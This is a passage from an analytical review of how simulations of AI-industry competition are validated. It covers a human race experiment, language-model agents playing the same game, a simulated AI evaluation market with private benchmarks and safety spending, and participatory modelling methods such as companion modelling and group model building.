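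The model fits best when β falls to 0.01 and μ rises to 0.05. At β = 2, a player who earns 10 points less than another will almost certainly copy the other's strategy. At β = 0.01, the probability is 52 per cent, and even a difference of 50 points raises it only to 62 per cent. With these values, the model reproduces the general pattern, including the small difference between the two higher risk levels.

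This is weak support for the theory. The modellers had three averages to match and two parameters to adjust, and they had chosen the strategies after seeing the regressions. Weaker selection and more random change also push the four strategies towards equal shares. With equal shares, the model produces exactly 50 per cent Unsafe play, because each strategy has a mirror image in the set. People's averages were between 56 and 64 per cent, so these changes were likely to bring the model closer to them whether or not people imitate those who earn more.

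The researchers did make one prediction before collecting the data to test it. After the first wave, the revised model implied that differences between groups would be clearer at a lower risk, so they added the 10 per cent group. Its members chose Unsafe more often, although the regression suggests that the difference may have other causes.

A better test compares behaviour that played no part in the fit, such as how players respond to a rival's last move. In an even mix of the four strategies, once the first rounds are over, simulated players choose Unsafe 88 per cent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move and 12 per cent after a Safe one. For people, the simpler regression's coefficient of 0.832 implies rates of roughly 67 and 47 per cent. Half the simulated players always copy their rival, which hardly any people do. The averages can still agree because the strategies' extremes cancel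 out.

### Language models in the same game

A modeller who uses language-model agents doesn't have to choose a set of strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which Han and Fernández Domingos wrote with a larger team, put language models into the same race and began by checking whether one of them could follow it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 685 questions about the game:

| Task | Correct answers |
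|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rule that Unsafe moves a player 1.5 steps, but usually couldn't work out the players' positions after such a move. If a simulated company can't tell whether it is ahead or behind, its choices cannot be evidence about how companies react to falling behind.

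The choices also depended on irrelevant details. In one test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the same game in several stories. Changing the story changed the model's moves when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did. The test wasn't perfectly balanced, and the model had failed the accompanying comprehension check, so the result mainly shows that its moves were not informed choices about the race.

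Larger models may well track the race better. The study audited only this one, however, and not the seven newer models whose play it compared with people's. Those models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds at very different rates. The last column below comes from separate machine-learning models that predicted each group's choices, and gives the share of the predictive weight that fell on the rival's last move:

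| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

Claude Opus 5's 43 per cent is misleading because the model played against a copy of itself. Both chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so the rival's last move merely indicated the risk level. The model's average of 33 per cent doesn't describe how it played at either level.

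The models also varied less than people. A clustering program sorted 760 records of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's records and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, and three covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's. The comparison somewhat favours people, since they supplied 340 of the records and each model only 60, and since it compares many individuals with one model asked the same thing many times. However, most studies that measured variation have found less of it in simulated agents than in people, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a review by Adornetto and colleagues.

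A simulation of a race can miss the danger if its developers are too alike. If one developer in five is reckless, a market of five developers drawn at random will include at least one reckless developer 67 per cent of the time. A simulation that gives all five the same moderately careful character would never include one, even if its average level of care were correct.

### Why a matching average is weak evidence

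GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54 per cent is close to the human rate of 56 per cent, but this is weak grounds for using it as a stand-in for people. With seven models' rates spread between 17 and 83 per cent, at least one would fall within two points of the human rate by chance about a third of the time.

Rewording the prompt gives a modeller even more freedom to adjust the results. When the researchers described GPT-5.4-nano as the most adventurous type of executive instead of the most cautious, its Unsafe rate rose by 98 percentage points. A modeller who keeps adjusting the description can therefore produce almost any average. This is calibration, and a match obtained this way doesn't test the model any more than the perfect fits in the section on calibration do.

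Language models can choose differently even when only the format of the prompt changes. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same payoff-maximising player in prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. The format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. Modellers therefore can't rely on a robustness test of one model to show that another model's results are robust.

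Very different populations can also have the same average rate of Unsafe choices. If everyone chooses Unsafe at random 56 per cent of the time, almost no pair gets through nine rounds without an Unsafe move. If 56 per cent of people always choose Unsafe and the rest never do, 19 per cent of pairs stay safe throughout. A regulator who wanted to know how often competition stays safe would get very different answers from the two populations.

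The difference matters most when a modeller changes the rules. For example, a government might want to know what would happen if developers had to publish their safety tests. People's choices depend heavily on what their rival has just done, so seeing a careful rival might make them more careful. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depend on it, so a simulation built on that model would probably show no effect. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 might get the direction of the effect right, even though the model's average rate of choosing Unsafe is far from the human one. For this question, it is better to validate how players react to one another than how often they choose Unsafe.

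The match with human choices may also not hold when the number of players changes. In three-player races, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 per cent of the time. Adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the increase may not be due to competition. There are no human results for three-player races, so nobody knows whether people would do the same.

### Believable text and tested mechanisms

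This study is careful by the standards of its field. It compares the models with people, repeats each condition and varies the wording. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations and found that subjective validation was the main method in 22 and the only method in 15. Sometimes the judge was another language model. Most studies based their conclusions on a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis the reviewers considered necessary, partly because language models are so expensive to run.

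Even studies with real data often tested the wrong thing. A researcher who simulates a social network usually wants to know how a new ranking algorithm would affect its users. The answer depends on when and how users react to each other, but the validation checks whether the simulated posts read like real ones. In a simulated AI race, the equivalent mistake would be to check whether a simulated chief executive's memos sound authentic instead of whether the company delays a product when a test goes badly or a rival is close.

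*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the published version of the review, argues that language models may make simulations harder to validate than written rules did. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer. Models tend to exaggerate the traits of the groups they imitate, and they can become erratic in situations unlike those in their training data. An unprecedented race between AI companies could well be such a situation.

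Larooij and Törnberg also point out that a very simple model like Schelling's can be useful without matching any real city, because anyone can see why it produces segregation. A detailed model can be useful if it matches observations. They argue that a simulation with language models is too complicated for people to see why it produces its results, and that there is rarely enough data to justify its detail. A defender could reply that companies argue, negotiate and make public promises, which neither Han and colleagues' strategies nor a formula can represent. Larooij and Törnberg accept that language models could open up such subjects. That is a good reason to build the simulations, but it doesn't make their numerical results trustworthy.

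Realistic agents would not be enough to validate the simulation either. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often treat a check on single agents as if it validated the whole simulation. Even if a language model reproduced every pattern in the two-player experiment, a simulated industry would still need the right number of developers, a realistic account of what customers pay for, and a correct rule for what happens to a company that comes second. The modeller supplies those parts, and the experiment does not test them.

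### When the model already knows the outcome

One test from the section on open systems is to fit a model to the years before the American export controls of October 2022 and check it on the years after. This works for a set of equations, which contains no information about the later years unless someone adds it, but not for a language model trained in 2026, whose training data covers both periods. If its simulated companies start stockpiling chips at the right time, the model may be responding to the simulated controls or repeating news reports from its training data.

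Larooij and Törnberg point out that language models are also trained on research papers, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may instead come from findings in the training data. For example, an agent that becomes reckless when it falls behind may be reproducing the well-known story of an AI race.

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, tried to measure how much this matters. He had language models run a fictional technology company through nine eras between 1990 and 2040. Departments wrote proposals, a "Red Team" criticized them, and a chief executive made the decisions. The company could use only facts from before each era began, and it kept a list of lessons from one era to the next. For the six eras from 1990 to 2020, a judge compared each decision with what had actually happened.

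In all four runs, scores rose over the six historical eras. The judge also tended to rate decisions with higher scores as less free from hindsight (a correlation of −0.58 within runs). The company may have been learning from its lessons, or the model may have been remembering the winners, since it probably knows more about recent technology than about the early 1990s. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the study had only four runs and two models, and the judge was the same model as the players.

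It did find a less obvious route for leakage, through the choice of which facts to include. One briefing for 1990 mentioned a proposal for linked documents, made the year before at the physics laboratory CERN, that became the World Wide Web. The proposal was real, but few people in 1990 would have put it in a short summary of the technology business. A briefing on AI for early 2018 that singled out the previous year's paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would give away the answer in the same way, even if every sentence was accurate.

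Ghosh proposes adding an era with an invented technological history and another that begins after the model's training data ends. Both could help validate simulations of AI competition. An invented industry shows how agents behave when the model has no memorised history to draw on, though there is no real record to compare them with. Events after the training data ends provide a real test, but the modeller has to keep using the old model because a newer one may have been trained on them. The modeller would need to store the model and its prompts, publish their predictions for the next year, and wait to compare those predictions with what happens.

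Disguising the companies' names takes less work but is less reliable. A model can easily identify the real companies and countries from a description of a chip designer with most of the market and a government that has just banned the designer's exports to a rival power.

### From paid participants to company boards

The volunteers had an average age of 28.5 and earned a fixed £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. They knew the exact risk of a setback, could not talk to their rival and never faced the same rival again. A company's directors can only estimate the risk. They know their rivals, answer to lawyers and investors, and decide over months. Their decisions can also harm people outside the company, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it.

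The game contains one incentive that real companies are unlikely to face. Players who lost the race ran no risk of a setback, however reckless they had been. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other starts with one Safe move and then always chooses Unsafe. The second player finishes half a step behind but expects to earn 17 points, compared with 12 for the winner. A developer that releases a dangerous product is liable for the damage whether it comes first or second. Anyone who uses the experiment to calibrate a race model should correct for this difference.

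A board is also a group, and groups may choose differently from their members. In a long series of experiments, the psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler found that groups playing Prisoner's Dilemma games were usually more competitive than individuals. If AI companies resemble those groups, the volunteers' 56 per cent is too low. But a company has people whose job is to object, and they may make it more careful.

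Ghosh's simulated company shows how much internal structure could matter. In all 24 historical eras, the judge rated the company better at recognising the coming change than at choosing what to build. The research department often named the right technology, but the board picked something closer to the existing business. In the run where the Red Team set numerical conditions for every project, the company ran cautious trials for fifty simulated years and never launched a product. Ghosh treats these results as findings about language models, not companies, but they still suggest that prompting one model to "be" a company leaves out internal structure that can change the decision.

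Several experiments could narrow the gap without access to any company:

- **Teams.** Groups of three or four, or managers from technology companies, could play the same race for larger sums.
- **A random head start.** If chance decides who begins a step behind, the effect of being behind no longer gets mixed up with the players' own recklessness.
- **No rival.** Every group in the experiment had a competitor, so the results can't show how much Unsafe play competition causes. A group that raced alone against a fixed target would provide the comparison.

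Records from real companies would be better evidence, but there are few of them. Suppose developers react to one another as strongly as the volunteers did, taking a safety shortcut in 67 per cent of decisions after a rival has taken one and in 47 per cent otherwise. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 180 independent decisions. If five leading developers each make three major release decisions a year, collecting that many would take twelve years, and outsiders would have to learn about every shortcut.

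Other industries have longer records than AI. Regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft hold dated files on many firms' tests, delays and recalls, which researchers could use to find out whether firms in those industries cut corners after a rival does. They could then check whether the few known cases in AI fit the same pattern.

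## A simulated AI market and the tests applied to it

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Yash Dave, Sang Truong, Serena Wang and Sanmi Koyejo simulate a market in which six AI developers compete for customers and funding. Their main result concerns benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. The simulated developers also decide each month how much to spend on safety. Dave and his co-authors checked their benchmark result in more ways than most researchers who use language-model agents, but checked the safety side of the model much less closely.

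### Who decides what

Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round stands for a month. Language models make the strategic choices, while fixed rules handle everything else:

| Actor | Number | Monthly task | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | Divide the budget and choose which benchmarks to prioritise | Language model |
| Evaluator | 1 | Score the developers and add new benchmarks | Fixed rules |
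| Regulator | 1 | Do nothing, or act on a scale from a request for pledges to a sanction | Language model |
| Funders | 4 types | Divide capital among developers | Language model |
| Media | 1 outlet | Report scores, incidents and announcements | Fixed rules |
| Customers | 51 segments | Stay with a developer or switch | Fixed rules |

The customer segments combine 17 kinds of user, such as lawyers or hospitals, with three ways of choosing. Some customers trust published scores, for example, while others rely on their own experience.

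The simulated developers have invented names, but their descriptions are based on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each simulated developer has a true level between 0 and 1 for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools to complete long tasks). No actor in the simulation can see these levels.

A developer divides its budget among research, safety and product. Research raises its abilities, mostly the ones it believes benchmarks reward. Safety spending raises its safety level and makes incidents less likely. Product spending improves its knowledge of what customers need and makes them slower to leave. The developer modelled on Anthropic starts with 30 per cent of its budget in safety, and the one modelled on Meta with 10 per cent. Each month the language model chooses whether to spend much more, more, the same, less or much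 less on each area. The program converts the choices into percentages and applies the average of the last three months, because a real company takes time to carry out a decision.

In a second version, fixed rules replace the language models. For example, a developer moves 12 percentage points of its budget from research to safety after a critical incident. A run with language models costs one or two dollars, and a rule-based run costs about a thousandth of that, so Dave and colleagues could run the rule-based version 50 times under each condition.

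### When private questions make a score less informative

Keeping a benchmark's questions private should make its scores more trustworthy, because developers can't train their systems on the questions. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. When they made all 13 benchmarks private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. Those three gaps widened in all ten runs with the main language model.

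A score in the simulation is a weighted average of the six abilities. The private version of a benchmark uses different weights from the public one, on the assumption that hidden questions test a slightly different mix of skills. The public clinical benchmark puts 65 per cent of its weight on knowledge and 20 per cent on reasoning. Across all 13 benchmarks, reasoning carries more weight than knowledge (about 26 against 16 per cent), so developers direct their research towards reasoning and their systems improve at it. The private clinical benchmark moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning, which raises scores without making the systems more useful to a doctor.

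A simplified example with only two abilities shows why privacy can have opposite effects on the same developer. Suppose its reasoning is at 0.70 and its knowledge at 0.50. Privacy cuts the weight on knowledge in the clinical benchmark from 75 to 60 per cent, and the weight on reasoning in a science benchmark from 80 to 65 per cent:

| | Public score | Private score | Customer satisfaction | Gap |
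|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 | Widens from 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 | Narrows from 0.08 to 0.05 |

The 10-to-three split depends on which benchmarks the simulation includes and which customers are counted. When the rule-based runs began with an extra benchmark for specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened. When Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. For those customers, privacy made the general benchmark and both coding benchmarks less informative.

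The finding is therefore that private questions can make a score more misleading if they reward what developers are already good at. Nobody has tested whether the private questions in any real benchmark do this.

### What the tests rule out

Dave and colleagues require their simulation to get the direction and order of effects right, but not their size. This follows Sargent's advice to state the required accuracy. The standard is modest, but they still can't check the simulation against a real market, because nobody can observe the same market once with public benchmarks and once with private ones. They instead test for other explanations of the result within the simulation.

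The language models may have reacted to the word "private" in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model, discussed the special features of private benchmarks in about 32 per cent of its monthly plans. But the rule-based planners, which can't read the label, produced the same direction of change in the gap for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The exception was a test of resistance to attacks, where the change was close to zero in both versions. The result can therefore occur without a language model reading the label. However, both versions use the same scoring formula, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in it.

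Private benchmarks also report scores only every three months, and this delay might have caused the changes. To test this, the researchers ran a condition with private reporting but unchanged weights. Each gap widened in four to seven of the ten language-model runs, about what chance would produce. When the weights had also changed, the gaps for three benchmarks widened in all ten runs. Together, these results are good evidence that the change in weights matters and that delay and random error do not.

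The researchers also repeated the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks with the largest gaps, both models gave the same order of conditions as Sonnet, with the largest gap when everything was public and the smallest when everything was private. The order is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Sonnet. This evidence is limited, though, because Opus comes from the same company as Sonnet and each new model had only three runs per condition. Other outcomes varied much more between models. In one matched set of runs, an index of market concentration on which a monopoly scores 1 was 0.53 with Sonnet, 0.48 with Opus and 0.37 with GPT-5.5. There is therefore much less reason to trust the simulation for studying mergers.

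Private benchmarks could change a gap either by leading developers to build different systems or by changing how the evaluator scores the same systems. To separate these effects, Dave and colleagues took the abilities at the end of each rule-based run and scored them with both sets of weights. This rescoring reproduced the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks and accounted for at least 93 per cent of its size. The abilities hardly differed between the public and private runs.

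This narrows the simulation's finding. Dave and colleagues attribute the result to the way developers respond. Developers favour reasoning in response to the set of benchmarks, whether the benchmarks are public or private, but at least in the rule-based runs they barely respond to privacy itself. The researchers did not rescore the language-model runs this way, so language models might react more strongly to privacy.

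Finally, Dave and colleagues audited their design against *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which lists six requirements for simulations that use language models. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, remember past events, receive neutral instructions and be unaware of the hypothesis. Researchers should also compare the results with data on real people. That paper's September 2026 version reports an audit of 576 studies, 91 per cent of which broke at least one requirement.

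That audit tested awareness by showing six language models the instructions from each study and asking them to infer its aim. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Dave and colleagues kept words such as "gaming" out of their prompts and invented names for the companies, but they report no such test. Claude could well recognise its maker in the description of one laboratory, which builds frontier models because it thinks safety problems appear at scale and hopes to draw rivals into a race to the top. Such recognition matters little for the benchmark result, which also appears without language models, but it could easily influence how much that laboratory spends on safety.

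### Whether a regression makes the simulation unnecessary

The last test bears on whether the simulation is needed at all. Dave and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each ability at the end of a run from the developer's starting level in that ability and the share of its starting budget allocated to it. They then multiplied the predicted abilities by the differences between private and public weights to predict the change in each gap.

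These predictions explained 97.4 per cent of the variance in the changes, compared with 97.6 per cent for the abilities that the simulation produced. Forty months of planning by language models therefore seem to add only 0.2 percentage points. In new runs where all developers started with identical abilities, the regression explained 95.5 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent for the simulation.

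Dave and colleagues reply that these percentages don't measure what the forty months contribute. Both methods use the difference between private and public weights, which is fixed for each benchmark, so both automatically capture most of the variation between benchmarks. In an invented example, privacy raises the gap by 10 points on two benchmarks and changes it by 1 point, up or down, on the other eleven. A method that gets the direction wrong on three of the eleven still recovers more than 90 per cent of the variance.

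They also found that the direction depends on what happens during a run. When they used the developers' starting abilities without any growth, they got the wrong direction on three benchmarks, including clinical reasoning. On average, developers start at 0.45 in reasoning and 0.43 in knowledge, so moving weight from one to the other has little effect until research has favoured reasoning. The regression avoids this error only because the researchers fitted it to the results of 62 simulation runs, so it summarises the simulation and couldn't have replaced it from the start.

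The reply is right about the statistic, and it shows that the explanation needs some account of how abilities grow. But the rule-based version already has one, so for this result the objection holds against the language models, though not against simulation in general.

Language models may matter more for other questions. In a separate comparison, Dave and colleagues let developers pay the evaluator for extra attempts at each benchmark. The market became more concentrated on average across 30 rule-based runs and less concentrated in both language-model runs. Neither effect is established, and the clearest sign that the planners make a difference comes from just two language-model runs.

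### Evidence for the assumptions

An appendix labels the assumptions behind the benchmark result as calibrated, anchored or stipulated. "Anchored" means that data or earlier research support an assumption's general form, and "stipulated" means that the researchers chose it without direct evidence. The table lists twelve assumptions:

| Label | Number | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1 | The three-month reporting delay |
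| Anchored | 2 | The six abilities; developers' starting levels |
| Part anchored, part stipulated | 3 | How customers choose; what they need; the private weights |
| Stipulated | 6 | The types of actor; the benchmarks' public weights; the scoring formula; how developers learn the weights; how funders respond; the rate and severity of incidents |

The labels make it unusually easy to see where the simulation lacks evidence, but they don't show how much each assumption matters. The reporting delay is the only calibrated assumption, and the test with unchanged weights suggests that it has little effect on the result. The delay is also calibrated indirectly, from how often eight leading developers improved their best benchmark scores, typically every 2.5 to 3.3 months. That measures the pace of new models, not how long evaluators wait before publishing private scores.

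The private weights matter far more. Data support the intended overall distance between the public and private weights, but Dave and colleagues chose by hand which abilities gain weight and which lose it. Those choices largely determine which benchmarks become less informative. For most benchmarks, the actual distances are also smaller than intended.

The labels for the incident rate are also inconsistent. The table lists the rate as stipulated, but a later passage describes it as anchored to a public database of AI incidents. A reader who saw only the later passage would think the rate had better support than it does.

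### What the simulation assumes about safety spending

None of the twelve assumptions covers what safety spending achieves. The appendix states that values without a listed source are modelling choices, so by the paper's own standard these rules are stipulated too. Each month, a developer's chance of an incident starts at 20 per cent. The program multiplies it by

1 − 1.5 × (share of the budget spent on safety)

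and then adjusts it for the developer's market share, the size of the market, recent serious incidents and any sanction. The result always stays between 2 and 50 per cent.

If a developer has 40 per cent of the market in the first month, has had no serious incidents and spends 15 per cent of its budget on safety, its chance of an incident is 14.0 per cent. Doubling the safety share to 30 per cent lowers this to 9.9 per cent. If the multiplier were 0.75 instead of 1.5, the same increase would lower the chance only from 16.0 to 14.0 per cent. A finding that the simulated developers had halved or doubled the benefits of safety spending would therefore largely reflect the researchers' choice of multiplier.

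The formula also leaves out past safety work and the absolute amount of money. A developer that has spent heavily on safety for three years and then stops soon faces the same risk as one that never spent much, if the two are otherwise alike. In Gan's models, however, safety research builds up knowledge that keeps reducing danger. Because of this difference alone, an official choosing between a one-off grant for safety research and a permanent spending requirement would reach different conclusions depending on which approach they used.

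Incidents can strongly affect who wins the market. Across 50 language-model runs, the final market share of the developer modelled on OpenAI ranged from 7 to 81 per cent. It ended with 7 to 44 per cent in the five runs where it had a critical incident in month 7, and with 39 to 74 per cent in the seven runs without a critical incident. The stipulated rule for incidents therefore strongly influences market share as well as the number of accidents.

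The rule-based version can't show whether competition erodes safety, because none of its four budgeting rules cuts safety spending. Three move money from research to safety, and the fourth moves money between research and product. A developer that is losing customers therefore takes money from research to spend more on its product.

The language-model version does allow such cuts, but the share spent on safety depends on the model. The average was between 20 and 24 per cent with Opus, 26 and 30 per cent with Sonnet, and 26 and 32 per cent with GPT-5.5. Under the formula, raising the share from 22 to 28 per cent lowers the chance of an incident by about 13 per cent. Changing the language model could therefore affect the results as much as a moderately successful safety policy.

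Developers also respond to regulation differently in the two versions. A rule-based developer moves 2 percentage points of its budget to safety for each recent intervention against it, up to 6 points. The language-model developers' instructions don't mention interventions, so an audit can influence their decisions only through its effects, such as less productive research. If audits raised safety spending more in one version than in the other, the cause might be the planners' different information rather than their different reasoning.

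The benchmark study also keeps the same six developers in the market throughout, so it can't show whether more competitors would lead to less safety spending. A useful next step would be to add a rule that lets developers cut safety when they fall behind, then vary the multiplier and the number of developers to see which conclusions depend on the assumptions. The rule-based version would suit this because it takes little compute. Calibrating the multiplier would require records of both safety spending and incidents at several companies.

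### A race simulation with fewer tests

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the proof of concept mentioned in the section on feedback models. Language models play the companies that made them, so Claude plays Anthropic, for example. The companies compete for computing power, capital and influence, and each may take two actions a year, such as lobbying its government. Juries of Claude, GPT and Gemini check the proposed actions and then score each company's conduct.

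DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L ran dozens of three-year simulations and compared four scenarios, one of which had no outside shocks. They tried different versions of the language models and found that newer ones did better. They don't report a rule-based comparison, a rescoring of the same runs, a simple model that might predict the results, or labels for the assumptions. They call their analysis preliminary and ask for more runs and proper statistics, which is reasonable for a proof of concept.

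The modellers' most informative test was to vary how the companies earn points. A company's total combines a score for its resources with the jury's score for its conduct. Companies bought computing power and invested when resources counted for more, but communicated more honestly and competed less for computing power when conduct did. Their restraint therefore depended heavily on a weight that the modellers chose. The simulation includes no action that represents spending on safety, so it can't show whether competition reduces such spending.

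Rescoring would be especially useful here. Claude made the largest relative gains, but it was also on the jury that scored the companies' conduct. Runs in which the companies exchanged messages received higher scores for general prosperity, but a jury of language models gave those scores too and may have favored cooperative language. People could rescore the saved runs without seeing the messages, or a new jury that excludes Claude could rescore them. If the advantages disappeared, they would have come from the judging rather than the companies' conduct.

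## How people build a model together

Dave and colleagues chose most of the rules in their simulated market themselves, including how far safety spending reduces incidents. People who have worked for an AI developer could have told them whether some of those rules are realistic. Modellers in other fields have two well-established procedures for building a model with people who know the system. Companion modelling grew out of research on shared water, land and forests, and group model building grew out of advising managers.

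### Companion modelling

Companion modelling alternates between a role-playing game and an agent-based model of the same situation. Barreteau (2003) and eleven other researchers set out its principles in a charter, *Our Companion Modelling Approach*. The game and the program have matching parts. A player corresponds to an agent, the player's role to the agent's rules, the board to the simulated environment, and a turn to a time step. A modeller can therefore carry a rule from one to the other. A typical cycle runs as follows:

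1. The researchers write a first model, which makes their own assumptions explicit.
2. They turn it into a game, and local people play it.
3. Players and researchers discuss where the game differs from real life.
4. The researchers revise the model or replace it, then run it for longer than anyone could play.
5. The participants look at the results and raise new questions, which start the next cycle.

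Suppose that farmers share an irrigation canal and that in the first model each farmer takes water whenever it is his turn. During the game, several players give up a turn to a neighbour who helped with their harvest. The modeller adds favours to the program and simulates twenty seasons. Farmers at the far end of the canal, who have little to offer anyone upstream, now run short of water in dry years. Nobody noticed this in the game because it lasted only three seasons.

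The charter's signatories expect to discard their assumptions as they learn from the field, so they end up with a family of models instead of one that grows more detailed. They distinguish modelling to understand a system from modelling to help people make a decision together. For the second aim, the charter puts the quality of the process above the quality of the choice. A model can help people decide together even if it forecasts badly. The charter states that no general theory of model validation exists and that these models need different procedures from those used in physics or biology.

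A game also raises a validation problem, because people may not act in it as they do in real life. Daré and Barreteau (2003) studied this relation between play and reality in *A role-playing game in irrigated system negotiation*. A farmer might share water generously in the game while his neighbours are watching, but open his gate at night at home to take extra. The modeller has to ask players afterwards which of their moves they would make outside the game, and preferably check their answers against records of who took water.

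### Group model building

Group model building relies on what people say about a system rather than how they act in a game, and usually produces a system dynamics model. In the qualitative form that Vennix describes, a client group and at least one experienced facilitator draw a causal diagram without a computer. In the quantitative form, modellers then turn the diagram into equations.

A team at the University at Albany documented one small project almost hour by hour. Luna-Reyes, Martinez-Moyano and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a group model-building intervention*, describe how they modelled the development of an information system for homeless shelters in New York State. There were two four-hour sessions, which included these steps:

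| Step | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hopes and fears | 30 | Each person writes down what they want from the project and what worries them |
| Concept model | 20 | A modeller demonstrates a small, deliberately crude simulation |
| Variables | 15–20 | The group lists the quantities that matter and votes on them |
| Behaviour over time | 45–60 | People sketch how these quantities changed and explain why |
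| Causal structure | 90 | The group says what raises and lowers the main stocks, while the facilitator draws |
| Reflection | 15 | A modeller retells the group's story using cleaner diagrams |
| Handover (second session) | 20 | The group compares its diagrams with the finished simulation and agrees to continue from it |

The concept model has to be bad enough to provoke objections, because if the group accepts it, nobody will suggest anything better.

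The modellers wrote the equations between the two sessions, which took 45 of the facilitation team's 155 person-hours. The clients spent 68 person-hours on the whole project but none on this step, and it involves more judgement than a diagram suggests. Suppose that a group draws an arrow showing that a developer tests its models less when it falls behind. Two quite different equations would fit the arrow:

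| Months behind | Weeks of testing, gradual decline | Weeks of testing, sudden drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A policy that narrowed the gap from four months to two would add four weeks of testing under the first equation and eight under the second. People who approved the arrow haven't necessarily approved either equation. The Albany team showed its clients some of the basic formulations in the second session, which gave the clients a chance to object. A modeller could go further and ask the group to fill in a table like this one before writing any equation.

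The clients in this project were researchers at a centre that had worked on and studied the information system. The shelter managers and state officials who had to cooperate to make the system work were not clients, so the model represents their behaviour at second hand. Luna-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that using the method to build theories in this way raises questions about validation.

### How much the participants may change

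Modellers use the word "participatory" for anything from a short questionnaire to shared control of a project. What matters is which parts of the model the participants have the power to change:

| Participants may change | What this could mean in a model of an AI race |
|---|---|
| The inputs | They estimate how likely a setback is when a developer skips precautions |
| The structure | They point out that business customers pay more for a safe product, and the modeller adds this |
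| The question | They ask what makes a company delay a release, instead of how large a fine should be |

A modeller who consults people only on inputs may misinterpret the numbers they give. In Han and colleagues' race, a setback wipes out everything a developer has gained. An engineer who has only seen setbacks that delayed work by a few weeks can't sensibly estimate the probability of a total loss. She may instead give the probability of the setbacks she knows, and the modeller will enter it as the probability of losing everything. If she can also change the model's structure, she can point out that it has the wrong kind of setback.

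The Albany clients helped to choose the question, spending 28 of their 68 hours in scoping meetings where the group decided which of seven government projects to model. This much control is risky when participants have something to gain. A company that chooses the question may prefer to study how export controls affect its foreign rivals rather than how audits would affect its own releases. For a model meant to inform regulation, it seems safer to let developers change the model's structure but share the choice of question among developers, regulators and the people who would bear the harm.

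### AI in welfare decisions

AI FORA, the largest attempt to build agent-based models of AI together with the people affected, concerned welfare offices rather than AI developers. The project studied how governments use or plan to use AI to decide who receives benefits. It carried out case studies in nine countries, and *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) presents models for Spain, Germany, Estonia, Iran and India.

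The participants included social workers, policymakers, charities and people from vulnerable groups. The project met the vulnerable people in "Safe Spaces" at Benedictine monasteries, presumably because they would feel freer to criticise a benefits office there than inside one.

Researchers first map the rules a country's welfare office uses to make decisions (Ruleset 1) and build an agent-based model in which applicants and social workers follow them. Workshop participants then play a game in which they assess applicants with realistic life stories, argue about what is fair and propose better rules (Ruleset 2). The researchers run the new rules in the model and show the results to the participants, who may revise the rules again.

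An invented example shows why people need the simulation as well as the game. Each month, ten people apply to an office that can help eight, and half of the applicants are urgent cases. If the office helps people in order of arrival, 24 people are waiting after a year, and a new applicant waits three months. Players who have just read the urgent applicants' stories vote to help those people first. In the model, urgent applicants then don't wait, but only three places a month remain for everyone else. The queue still contains 24 people after a year, and a new non-urgent applicant waits eight months. The players may still prefer their rule, or they may reserve a few more places for people who have waited longest.

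Once the participants agree on a set of rules, the researchers apply it to a synthetic population, which statistically resembles the real one but contains no real person's data. They then train a prototype AI tool to reproduce the agreed rules rather than past decisions, which may have been biased. Participants judge whether the tool's advice is fair, legitimate and workable. In separate workshops, officials discuss whether the law and the institutions would allow the new rules.

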